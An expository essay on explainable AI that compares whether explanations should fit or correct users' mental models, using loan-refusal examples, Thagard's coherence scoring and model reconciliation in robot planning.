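# AI explanations and users' mental models: when agreement with what people believe helps and when it misleads

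## Mental models and what it means for an explanation to fit one

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The work began before the field had that name. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025). In this field, an explanation is an account of why or how a system produced a particular output from a particular input. People who receive an explanation already have beliefs about the subject, and usually a few about the system, and they judge the explanation against both.

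Suppose a lender's AI system turns down a loan application, and the lender has to give the applicant a reason. If the reason is "low income", most people would accept it, since someone who earns little has little to repay with. If the reason is "the browser you used to apply", the applicant will probably think that something has gone wrong. But whether a reason is true depends on what the software did with the application, not on how sensible the reason sounds. Software trained on past loans may well have picked up that users of one browser default more often.

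The browser example has some basis in research. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses a study in which employees who had installed a browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Credit scoring tends to keep to features with an obvious link to default, such as past payment history. US law also requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. The official sample form lists 24 reasons, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but a lender that refused someone because of their browser would have to write that in under "other".

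### Beliefs about lending and beliefs about the software

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain it, predict it and decide what to do. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a novice who believes that a computer shows whatever they type and remembers it once they press "save". This picture leaves out nearly everything about computers, but the novice can still use it to predict that switching the machine off before saving will lose the work.

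In their terms, a model like the novice's is functional, meaning it covers how to use a thing but not how it works in detail. A structural model is a detailed understanding of how and why the thing works. A software developer and the novice will make the same prediction about the unsaved work, but only the developer has much idea what to try when saving fails. In the loan case, a functional model of the lender's system might cover which boxes to fill in, how long the answer takes, and that a higher income usually helps. A structural model would include which inputs the software scores, how it weighs them against each other, and that it derived those weights from earlier borrowers' records.

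Besides beliefs about the software, the applicant has beliefs about lending itself. Martens and colleagues distinguish the question "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first is about a piece of software, while the second is about money, work and debt. Their answers can differ because the software can rely on proxies, which are inputs that go along with repayment without causing it. A browser is at best a proxy. According to Martens and colleagues, even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble keeping the two questions apart.

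A user brings two mental models to an explanation. The domain model is what the user believes about the subject, such as what makes borrowers repay. The system model is what the user believes about the AI, such as how it scores borrowers.

### Kinds of explanation, and ways for them to be good or bad

Many explanations of AI are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. For a refused loan application, an attribution might show how much of the refusal came from income and how much from existing debts. Two well-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes how LIME works. LIME generates many artificial applications, gets the system's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, counting the applications closest to the real one more heavily. The weights in the linear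 model are the explanation. SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory formula for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it.

An explanation of an image prediction is usually a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that mattered to the prediction. For a language model, the explanation can be a reasoning text, the step-by-step writing that the model produces before its answer. This text reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, but it may not be one.

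Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what made the system give its output. If the lender's notice lists unstable employment as the reason but the software never used employment data, the notice is unfaithful, however reasonable it sounds. Kulesza and colleagues call this property soundness, or "nothing but the truth", and Sokol and Flach use the same word. Completeness, "the whole truth", is how much of the system's working the explanation covers. A designer can trade one against the other. Explaining a complicated system with a simpler stand-in reduces soundness, while describing only part of the real reasoning reduces completeness. Sokol and Flach define completeness slightly differently, as how far an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it, which can be measured as the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. LIME's explanations are not complete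 at all by that standard, since each holds only for the one application it explains.

Explanations of credit decisions are incomplete almost by design. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the "principal reasons" in US refusal notices cover only some of the features behind a decision. The same is true of counterfactual explanations, which name a change that would have reversed the decision ("with $200 more income you would have got the loan"). Selbst and Barocas retell a hypothetical by Winnie Taylor in which a scoring system adds up points for eight features and an applicant misses the pass mark by one point. All eight are true reasons for the refusal, because one more point on any of them would have changed the result. Naming income alone would be faithful but badly incomplete, while naming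 all eight would conflict with the view of the Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the rules, that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. An example from Selbst and Barocas illustrates how weakly plausibility can depend on the facts. Researchers had applied LIME to an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies and found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. This makes sense to people because they expect to see wolves in snow. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up. They suggest that the story would have been just as convincing if it had been the huskies.

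Confirmation bias, the tendency to give information more weight because it agrees with what one already believes, makes this worse. A loan officer who has always thought that income decides repayment will be inclined to accept "low income" as an explanation and to question "browser", regardless of what the software actually did.

### Three meanings of coherence

Researchers tend to use the word "coherence" to describe how an explanation fits a mental model, but they mean at least three different things by it.

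The most common meaning of fit is agreement with prior beliefs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, defines coherence as agreement with prior knowledge and beliefs, and describes it as "plausibility or reasonableness to users". *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) instead lists plausibility and agreement with prior beliefs separately, as related notions. The separation seems right. In an interview about the finding that linked browser choice to job tenure, the chief analytics officer of the company involved suggested that anyone who takes the time to install Firefox is an informed consumer. That sounds plausible, even though few people can have had a prior belief about browsers and job tenure for it to agree with. Still, agreement with prior beliefs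 does help an explanation gain acceptance. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social science, reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory that people more readily accept explanations consistent with what they already believe.

Coherence can also mean the absence of contradiction across cases. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, count an explanation as successful if it leaves the user with a mental model that further observations of the system do not contradict. Suppose the applicant concludes from "low income" that the software refuses everyone below a certain income, then hears that a neighbour who earns less got a loan. The applicant now has to revise the model. Jacovi and colleagues see such revision as part of explaining, which they define as finding contradictions and repairing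 the model until no more turn up. Since nobody can check every case, they consider a model "correct enough" once a reasonable search has found no contradictions. An explanation does not have to match prior beliefs under this definition, so "browser" can succeed if the applicant can keep using it to predict what the software does. They also regard faithfulness as useful but not necessary, partly because a completely faithful explanation that people can read is probably unattainable.

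The remaining meaning of fit is that a system's explanations are consistent over time. In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) start from the consistency people expect of each other. If Alan says that he prefers sausages to poultry, his friends expect him to choose the sausages next time. Dix and colleagues then sort the ways in which an AI system can violate that expectation. A new decision may contradict an old explanation, or the decisions may agree while the reasons differ, as when two similar applicants are both refused, one for income and the other for length of employment. If the lender retrains the software in between, even the same application may get a new decision or a new reason. Some of these inconsistencies are justified, because an explanation may have been valid only for cases close to the original one, and a model retrained on new data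 ought to change. Others are produced by the explanation method. Martens and colleagues describe running SHAP twice on one credit decision, with different random seeds, and getting two different sets of important features.

The last two meanings overlap, because the neighbour's loan that conflicts with the applicant's mental model may also contradict what the lender said earlier. But Jacovi and colleagues compare what the user has come to believe with what the system does, whereas Dix and colleagues compare the system's decisions and explanations with one another. Neither comparison involves what the user believed at the outset. An explanation could therefore pass both tests and still seem absurd to every new applicant, as "browser" might, or fail both and seem obvious to everyone, as "low income" might. Without a qualifier, the word is best kept for agreement with prior beliefs, which is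 how Sokol and Flach use it.

### Which model should the explanation fit?

Sokol and Flach include coherence in their checklist for judging explanation methods. An explanation should be consistent with what the user already knows about the subject, which they call the user's "mental model of the domain". They then add that a mental model can be functional or structural, a distinction they cite from *Tell Me More?* (2012), a study by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues of people learning to adjust a music recommender. The structural knowledge in that study was knowledge of the recommender, such as how it decides that two artists are similar, rather than knowledge of music.

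The requirement concerns beliefs about the domain, but its vocabulary comes from research on beliefs about the system. This small slip does not affect most of the checklist, but it obscures the question of which beliefs an explanation should fit. Martens and colleagues leave the same question open when they define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, without saying which model.

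A user's model of the domain and their model of the system need not be equally good. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, describe domain experts as people with deep knowledge of their own field and little or no expertise in machine learning. For example, a loan officer with decades of experience can understand lending well but know very little about the lending software. If the software relied on an applicant's browser but the explanation cites low income, the explanation fits the officer's excellent model of lending while making their poor model of the software worse. An explanation that cited the browser would conflict with what the officer knows about borrowers, but it would be more informative.

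The common methods don't account for this either. Sokol and Flach argue that a system can only make its explanations agree with a user's beliefs if it contains some representation of those beliefs, and they note that LIME has none. When a LIME explanation matches what the officer believes, it is not because the method was designed to produce that match.

There are three views on what designers should do about users' beliefs. One is that explanations should fit them, on the grounds that people will neither follow nor use an explanation that clashes with what they know. Another is that explanations should correct them, so that the loan officer comes away with a better understanding of the software or of lending. The third is that an explanation should report the system's reasoning whatever the user believes, and should be judged by how faithfully it does so. Much of the disagreement depends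 on how people behave, including whether they accept explanations because these match what they already thought, and whether a structural model of a system protects them better than a functional one. It also depends on whether people can spot flawed reasoning behind an explanation that makes sense to them and, if they mostly cannot, whether a different design could get them to question the belief that made it seem sensible.

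## The view that explanations should fit what the user believes

People explaining something usually guess what the listener already knows, leave that out and supply what seems to be missing. Those who want explanations to fit the user's beliefs think AI systems should do the same. They argue that an explanation is meant to help someone understand, and that it can do so only if it connects with what that person already thinks.

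There is decent evidence that people fit their explanations to what they think the listener knows. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller's survey of the social science, describes an experiment in which participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained to a partner why he had done it. Some thought the partner already knew about George, some thought the partner knew about the fight, and the rest thought the partner knew about neither. Participants adjusted their explanations accordingly, picking unusual causes they believed the partner had not heard of.

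Miller connects this with Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, which are roughly to say only what you believe, say only as much as necessary, be relevant and be clear. Breaking these rules can mislead people. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* that explaining something a person already understands may lead them to think they haven't understood it. Extra detail can also weaken the effect of useful information. In another experiment from Miller's survey, people predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied. When they also got irrelevant facts about him, their predictions became less extreme, apparently because they assumed the facts might matter. The effect went away when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random.

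Grice's rules forbid saying what one believes to be false, so tailoring an explanation in this sense means choosing among true reasons. Lenders often have more true reasons than they need to give, like the eight behind the refusal decided by a single point. Picking the ones the applicant will understand seems better than picking at random. The view is strongest here because the explanation can fit what the applicant believes without being any less faithful.

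### Coherence, novelty and personalisation

Sokol and Flach make the idea a requirement, U7, for explanation methods. Their reasoning starts with whether the user expected the prediction.

Users who expected the AI's decision usually won't care about the reasoning behind it. An applicant with no job and large debts expects a refusal, reads "low income" and puts the letter away. Users will care, however, if the reasoning contradicts itself or conflicts with general knowledge. The same applicant would look again at a letter that gave "income too high" as the reason.

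If a prediction surprises the user, they compare the explanation with their own mental model to work out what happened. Suppose an applicant with a good salary and no debts is refused a loan because of their browser. Nothing in their model of lending connects browsers with loans. Under U7, the explainer should fill that gap, perhaps by adding that past borrowers who applied through this browser defaulted more often. The applicant may still think the decision unfair, but they can now see how software that learns from old records could arrive at it. An explanation can therefore fit someone's beliefs without repeating them, by starting from something they accept, such as that lenders study who repaid, and adding the step they lacked.

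Sokol and Flach conclude that users are more likely to accept an explanation whose arguments agree with their beliefs. They attribute this partly to confirmation bias, but U7 includes nothing to counter it. They also call coherence highly subjective, but say that every explanation should respect universal laws such as the ordering of numbers. A letter implying that $30,000 is less than $25,000 would fail that requirement for any reader.

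The exception for flawed logic is the weak point because it protects users only if they notice the flaw. They would have to notice it in an explanation of something they expected, and Sokol and Flach themselves say that this is when users care least about the reasoning.

Taken alone, U7 would also favour explanations that tell people nothing new. Under requirement U8, novelty, an explanation should instead avoid the mundane and point to something surprising, such as a rare value of some feature. If a system is meant to help people understand a phenomenon, highlighting relations they already know is no use. Sokol and Flach accept that novelty, coherence and plausibility have to be traded against each other, and they add that an explanation should stay consistent with the user's mental model only "as long as it is correct".

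Requiring the beliefs to be correct answers the complaint that fitting explanations to beliefs means confirming people's mistakes. But the explanation "low income" would still mislead the experienced loan officer, whose beliefs about lending are correct, if the software had based its decision on the browser. The qualification works only if "correct" also covers the officer's beliefs about the software.

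The qualification also depends on the explainer knowing what the user believes. Criterion U10, personalisation, requires the explanation method to model the user's background knowledge and mental model. Designers can build in such a model beforehand, through the data or the explainer's settings, or let it develop through interaction with the user. Sokol and Flach consider personalisation the hardest of their criteria to satisfy. Coherence and novelty both depend on it, and LIME offers none of the three.

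One way to avoid this difficulty is to let users tailor the explanations themselves. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe Glass-Box, a system they built to explain loan decisions in conversation. The decisions come from a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no splits) trained on a German credit data set. Users pick one of ten fictional applicants and question the decision by voice or by typing. "Why?" returns the counterfactual explanation that changes the fewest features. "Why despite?" returns a counterfactual that leaves out a feature the user names, and "Why given?" returns one that includes it. Users can also ask "What if?" and supply the change themselves.

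Glass-Box takes its explanations from the same tree that makes the predictions, so they are always faithful to the model. The user's preferences affect only which true counterfactual it shows, which makes it close to the best case for fitting explanations to users. Even so, a user who is sure that income decides everything may ask only "Why given income?" Every answer will then include a change in income, sometimes alongside other features, and the user may never learn that changing something else alone would have reversed the decision. Sokol and Flach refined the system using feedback from demonstrations at an AI conference and a public festival. Such feedback is useful for finding out what people want to ask, but it doesn't establish that they understood the tree better afterwards.

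### From Thagard's theory to a design rule

The psychology behind these requirements is older than explainable AI, and much of it reached the field through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller says people judge explanations mainly by their probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs. He thinks probability matters less than one might expect. For example, a faulty seal is a better explanation of the Challenger space shuttle explosion than oxygen in the atmosphere, because everybody takes the oxygen for granted. This is so even though the oxygen was certainly a cause and the seal's role is less certain.

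Miller's advice to designers depends on what they want. If a system should report the most likely causes of an event, the other criteria can help it choose among those causes. If it should generate trust, those criteria count "beside or even above likelihood". This goes much further than choosing among true reasons, since a lender that wanted trust could give "low income" when "browser" was the likelier cause. Miller holds that truth is necessary for a good explanation, but a footnote uses the term to include anything that the person receiving the explanation considers likely, which would allow "low income".

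Miller relies on Thagard for his account of coherence, but Thagard's theory covers more than agreement with prior beliefs. In *Explanatory coherence*, Thagard (1989) tried to explain how people choose between rival hypotheses, both in science and in everyday life. A hypothesis coheres with the facts it explains and with other hypotheses that help to explain them, while contradictory propositions "incohere". People accept a hypothesis if it coheres better overall than its competitors. Thagard implemented these principles in a computer program, ECHO, and applied it to historical disputes, including Lavoisier's case for oxygen against the phlogiston theory and Darwin's case for evolution against creationism. In both disputes the newer theory overturned an established belief, so coherence in Thagard's sense does not always favour what people already think.

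The theory of explanatory coherence can favour something new because it gives observations a special status. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives them "a degree of acceptability on their own" because experience has taught us that they are usually right. A person may still reject an observation that fits with nothing else they accept. Thagard also treats two hypotheses as rivals if they explain the same fact and have no explanatory connection with each other. For example, scientists argue over whether a meteorite or a fall in sea level killed the dinosaurs, although both could have contributed.

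Most of Thagard's theory did not carry over into explainable AI. Miller's summary and U7 keep only the point that explanations should fit prior beliefs. Neither gives observations a role, though in Thagard's theory observations can defeat a prior belief.

The experiments that Miller describes also mainly test the other criteria. In one study, participants read about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one in which she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. A later study found that people often stuck with a single cause even when given information that made several separate causes more likely. These results give good reason to think that people like simple explanations that account for many observations. They are weak evidence that people prefer explanations that fit their prior beliefs,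 since the participants had none about Cheryl.

### Scoring a refused loan

In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) made the theory precise enough to calculate with. In their model, a person must accept or reject each item in a set, such as beliefs, hypotheses and observations. Some pairs of items have a positive link, which is satisfied if the person accepts both or rejects both. Other pairs have a negative link, which is satisfied if the person accepts exactly one. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent set of choices is the one whose satisfied links have the highest total weight.

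If only links counted, there would be an absurd result. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in *Coherence*, a textbook chapter on this model, show that a person could swap every acceptance for a rejection and every rejection for an acceptance without changing the total. Believing that the moon is made of cheese would be as coherent as believing that it isn't, provided that everything else flipped too. Thagard and Verbeurgt's remedy is to favour certain items, such as observations, while leaving it possible to reject them. In Blokpoel and van Rooij's version, accepting a favoured item adds a score of its own:

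total = scores of the favoured items accepted + weights of the links satisfied

For example, an applicant has just learned that the lender refused the loan. There are four items: the refusal (D), the hypothesis that income caused it (H1), the hypothesis that the browser caused it (H2), and the applicant's prior belief that lenders look at income (B). Accepting D scores 1 because the applicant has the refusal letter. Accepting B also scores 1. Thagard reserves this kind of score for data, but he counts generalisations from observations as data, and a belief about lenders could be one. Each hypothesis would explain the refusal, so each has a positive link of weight 1 to D. B has a positive link of weight 1 to H1. The two hypotheses compete, so they have a negative link of weight 3. All the weights are illustrative.

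| What can score | Weight | Applicant accepts "income" | Applicant accepts "browser" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the refusal (D) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepting the prior belief (B) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income explains the refusal (H1 and D) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Browser explains the refusal (H2 and D) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prior belief supports income (B and H1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Income and browser conflict (H1 and H2) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
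| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The income explanation scores 7 and the browser explanation scores 6. Accepting both hypotheses would satisfy every positive link but lose the 3 points for the conflict, leaving 5. The difference between income and browser comes entirely from the prior belief. If accepting B scored nothing, the applicant could reject it along with income without losing points, and both explanations would score 6.

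"Income" is a sensible guess, because the applicant has no information about the software and low income is a common reason for refusing credit. But the table contains only the applicant's beliefs and a letter, neither of which depends on what the software did, so income would win 7 to 6 even if the browser had caused the refusal.

### When there is evidence for the browser

Suppose the applicant resubmits the same form from a different browser and gets the loan. This result is a new item, E, with a positive link of weight 2 to H2. Accepting E scores an amount *e*, which represents how much the applicant believes the result before considering what it implies.

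If the applicant rejects the test result and keeps believing the income explanation, the total is 9: the earlier 7, plus 2 for the new link, which counts because the applicant rejects both items it joins. If the applicant accepts the result and switches to the browser explanation, the total is 8 + *e*. Accepting the result while still believing the income explanation gives 7 + *e*. So whenever *e* is below 1, rejecting the result is the most coherent choice.

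This is uncomfortable, because the test, unlike the applicant's belief about lenders, bears directly on what the software did. But it can be reasonable, since the lender may have updated its software between the two applications, or a person may have looked at the second one. Blokpoel and van Rooij give the example of a prime minister who regularly arrives at parliament by bicycle. An onlooker would normally conclude that he cycles to work, but may doubt it after noticing that a camera crew is always waiting for him. A theory that forced people to accept every observation would not allow for this sensible doubt.

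Defenders of coherence can reply that good evidence gets a high *e*. If several applicants ran the same test and got the same result, *e* might rise to 2, and the browser would then win by 10 to 9. Thagard and Verbeurgt argue more generally that observation and experiment involve causal contact with the world, so a method that gives them priority should tend to produce beliefs that agree with the world and not just with each other.

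I think the reply successfully defends Thagard's theory. It gives less support to the design rule, because *e* is the user's estimate, and most users never run a test. They get a letter from the lender, and how much they believe it depends on how they see the lender. In one experiment in Miller's survey, people read an account of a car accident from either a bystander or the driver, and they trusted the bystander more. A lender explaining its own refusal is in much the same position as the driver.

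A high *e* may not be enough to displace a strong prior belief. Suppose the experienced loan officer sees the same test result, but accepting B scores 3 and its link to income weighs 3. Rejecting the test and keeping income now scores 13, while accepting the test and believing in the browser alone scores 10 + *e*. The officer can also accept the test and still believe in income, either by treating the test as irrelevant or by deciding that income and browser both counted. Each of these options scores 11 + *e*, which is higher than the score for the browser alone, however good the evidence is.

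The order in which people learn things could matter too. Thagard and Verbeurgt consider a procedure that takes items one at a time, accepts or rejects each, whichever adds more to the total, and never goes back. They don't recommend it, but they suspect that it partly describes how people with limited memory and attention reason, and they call for experiments to test this. Suppose the original applicant, with the original weights, takes in the refusal, then the belief about lenders, then income, then the browser, and finally the test. The applicant has rejected the browser before reaching the test, so rejecting the test scores 2 and accepting it scores *e*. The applicant rejects the test unless *e* is above 2, and even then doesn't reconsider income.

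This also makes personalisation look harder. To work out which explanation a user would find most coherent, a system would need the user's beliefs, the links between them and the weights, and would then have to search the combinations. Five items can be accepted or rejected in 32 ways, but 100 items allow more than 10^30. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that no efficient method can solve the problem in general, on the standard assumption that a large family of hard problems has no efficient solution. One approximation guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible score, but Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that a nearly optimal score can belong to a very different set of beliefs. For example, with *e* at 0.5, income scores 9 and browser scores 8.5, so the runner-up has 94% of the winning score but gives the opposite reason for the refusal.

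### Settling for a plausible story

The scoring model assumes that people weigh the alternatives. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) doubt that they usually do. They apply the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of sensemaking, the process by which people fit surprising events into a framework they can act on. Weick holds that people need a good story more than an accurate one, because they have to filter information they can't fully take in and can only find out whether their reading was accurate after acting on it. Kaur and colleagues infer that people who have a plausible explanation of a prediction will not look for the accurate one.

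Their example is a radiologist who uses an image classifier to help diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The saliency map highlights parts of the lungs, as expected, but also areas near the edge of the image, because the classifier has partly learned to rely on marks that depend on how the X-ray was taken. The radiologist might see the highlighted lungs and look no further. Or they might notice the highlighted edges but decide that the patient had been coughing and couldn't keep still. Having found a harmless explanation, they would no longer count the edges as evidence against the classifier.

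Showing people every reason does not solve this problem, according to Kaur and colleagues, because people choose among the reasons themselves. In their hypothetical example, a social media platform removes a post by a conservative user who opposes COVID-19 vaccination. The platform gives her four reasons: the type of content, her previously flagged posts, the topic, and her predicted political affiliation. She considers only the last one because it doesn't challenge her view of herself. All four reasons may be faithful, but she still ends up with an explanation that fits what she already believed.

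Kaur and colleagues draw these claims from a theory and illustrate them with imagined users, but they do not present these cases as proof of the psychology. Experiments would have to test whether matching people's beliefs really makes them accept an explanation. If the claims are right, designers have a practical reason to care about fit, because people may not use an accurate explanation that seems implausible to them. Kaur and colleagues conclude instead that systems should encourage people to doubt what they see. In their radiologist example, a map that highlighted only the lungs would fit the doctor's beliefs better than the real one, but it would remove the only visible sign that the classifier was using the edges of the picture.

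## The view that explanations should correct the user's model

On the view that explanations should correct what users believe, an explanation succeeds by changing the user's mental model so that the system's behaviour then makes sense to them. A saliency map that showed the radiologist only the lungs would fail by this standard, even if the radiologist readily accepted it.

The most precise version of this idea comes from automated planning, in which a program finds the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) criticized planning programs for mostly justifying plans in terms of the program's own model, a practice they called a "soliloquy". An engineer who knows the program well may follow such an explanation, but anyone else will judge the plan against a different model and may find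 it strange.

### Reconciling two models

A planning model lists the available actions, what each one requires, changes and costs, the starting situation, and the goal. Chakraborti and colleagues compare the robot's own model, R, with H, the model the human thinks the robot has. H can be wrong about the robot (such as what it must do before it moves) or about the world (such as where the walls are). H therefore contains parts of both the user's system model and their domain model, and the method corrects both in the same way.

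The robot chooses a plan that is the cheapest possible according to R. The human needs an explanation if H contains something cheaper:

cost of the plan in R = lowest possible cost in R

cost of the plan in H > lowest possible cost in H

One solution is for the robot to drop its plan and do what the human expects. Planning researchers call this an explicable plan, and it is the nearest equivalent to fitting an explanation to the user's beliefs. Model reconciliation keeps the plan and changes H instead. An explanation is a set of corrections to H, all of which must agree with R. If H′ is the human's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

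cost of the plan in H′ = lowest possible cost in H′

An explanation is "complete" here when the human can no longer think of a better plan, even if the explanation covers little of how the system works.

Listing every difference between the models would always satisfy this condition, but the list could be very long. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that satisfies it. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that keeps satisfying it whatever else the human later learns about R.

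A program finds a minimally complete explanation by starting from H and trying larger and larger sets of corrections until one works. It finds a minimally monotonic explanation by starting from R and looking for the most corrections it can leave out. In a block-stacking problem with ten differences between the models, two or three corrections were usually enough for a complete explanation. In another test with ten differences, the search took between 48 seconds and almost two hours, depending on the problem.

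### A robot that has to tuck its arms

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck its arms and lower its torso before it moves. It has to carry a block from one place to another. Everyone agrees about picking the block up and putting it down, so we can ignore those steps. Suppose every other action costs 1.

The human expects the one-step plan "move" but sees the two-step plan "tuck, move". They don't know that moving requires tucked arms and a lowered torso, or that tucking the arms also lowers the torso. A separate "crouch" action only lowers the torso.

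| What the human knows | Cheapest plan they can think of | Its cost | Cost of "tuck, move" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | move | 1 | 2 |
| Moving requires tucked arms | tuck, move | 2 | 2 |
| Moving requires tucked arms and a lowered torso | tuck, crouch, move | 3 | impossible |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers it | tuck, move *or* crouch, move | 2 | 2 |
| All three facts | tuck, move | 2 | 2 |

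The minimally complete explanation is the single fact that the robot must have its arms tucked to move. This fact rules out the plan the human preferred, which leaves 2 as the lowest possible cost. It doesn't lower the cost of the robot's plan.

The human still knows nothing about the torso. If they later read in the manual that the robot has to lower it before moving, they will think the robot needs to tuck, crouch and move. The plan they had just accepted will then look impossible, even though everything they have learned is true.

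The minimally monotonic explanation avoids this by stating that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. No further fact about the robot can then make "tuck, move" look worse than an alternative. But the human may conclude that "crouch, move" would do just as well, when it would leave the robot's arms out. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that Fetch can topple over if the person navigating it thinks the preparations are unnecessary. Even the stricter kind of explanation guarantees only that the human will approve of this plan, not that they could safely make one of their own.

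Chakraborti and colleagues regard leaving things out of an explanation as an advantage. Doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. Such omissions are reasonable if the human only has to approve a robot's plans, but much less so if they will be driving the robot.

### The search-and-rescue studies

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a study also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In their scenario, a robot searched a damaged building while a commander outside relied on a map made before the disaster.

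In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's part and each explained 12 routes by marking corrections on the commander's map. Twelve had to show that the route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten had to do the same with as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimally complete explanations. This suggests that such explanations come fairly naturally to people, although annotating a map leaves little room for any other kind. Many participants added written comments anyway, and they were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

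In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps, each with a route, and had to decide whether the route was the best possible or just one that worked. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for asking for an explanation, and could pass without losing any. The experimenters also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving a route the robot couldn't follow, though the robot could follow all of them.

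Participants who asked for an explanation mostly gave the right answer. They also handled explanations that showed only that a route would work, without proving it was the best, so they were not simply approving whatever the robot had explained. Most said the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

The study also suggests how much worse plans become when they fit people's beliefs instead of correcting them. The robot's best plans cost 5.5 on average and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that looked best on the commander's outdated map needed no corrections but cost 16. A compromise with one correction cost 8.5. Participants also asked for explanations about a third of the time when the route was the best one on their own map, apparently because checking a route is hard work and mistakes carried a large penalty.

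These results are good evidence that people can follow the reasoning from a correction to a plan. They are weaker evidence on whether people will accept a correction they dislike. Participants had only just been given the map and had no attachment to it, whereas the experienced loan officer has spent decades learning what makes borrowers repay. The robot's corrections were also always true, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would notice a false one.

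### Beliefs that later cases don't contradict

Model reconciliation needs the AI's model and the user's model to be in the same format. A planning robot has a list of facts that a program can compare with the user's beliefs, but an image classifier has no such list. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need one. It checks whether later cases contradict the user's mental model.

They argue that contradictions arise because users fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. For example, a classifier labels a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation lists the concept "whiskers" as a factor. The user assumes that the classifier detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for them. If so, the user will be surprised when it treats a picture of grass without whiskers the same way. In another of their examples, a program rates the restaurant review "Best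 Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights "Mexican". The user can't tell whether the nationality matters or only the fact that the word refers to food.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore want explanations to state what in the input mattered, how the system interpreted it, and what change would have produced a different result. They also want users to be able to try other cases themselves.

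This test can catch mistakes that the cost condition misses. Someone who thinks that Fetch only needs to crouch would discover the mistake at the first attempt, though Fetch might fall over. But the test depends on which cases the user sees. If every cat picture they see contains both whiskers and long grass, nothing will contradict their mistake, and the explanation will count as a success.

Users can also run into contradictions because a system's explanations don't agree with one another. Dix and colleagues suggest four ways of dealing with this. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was below $30,000, and then lends to a similar applicant who earns $28,000. The lender's system could:

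- point out the inconsistency and say that the cases differ;
- explain it, for instance by showing a past borrower, similar to both applicants, who doesn't fit the earlier explanation;
- retrain on artificial cases that agree with the earlier explanation, to make such inconsistencies less likely;
- store the earlier explanation as a rule and apply it to all sufficiently similar applications.

Retraining and stored rules change the system to match the explanations it has already given, whereas model reconciliation would change people's beliefs to match the system. Once "income below $30,000" is stored as a rule, it correctly explains later refusals, even if it explained the original one poorly. Applicants can then rely on the explanations they get, but the lender may be turning people down because of an error in an old explanation. Two rules can also conflict when they cover the same applicant,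 so the system needs a way to choose between them.

### Who needs correcting?

A robot can correct a user's model only if it has access to that model. Chakraborti and colleagues simply assume that it does, and that the human plans as well as the robot. Sokol and Flach's personalisation requirement also raises the problem of how to obtain the user's model.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, accept that people are not perfectly rational planners and suggest letting users name the plan they expected. The explanation then only has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) mentions explanations that work for several possible user models, for when the robot doesn't know which one the user has. With these, some users will presumably hear things they already know.

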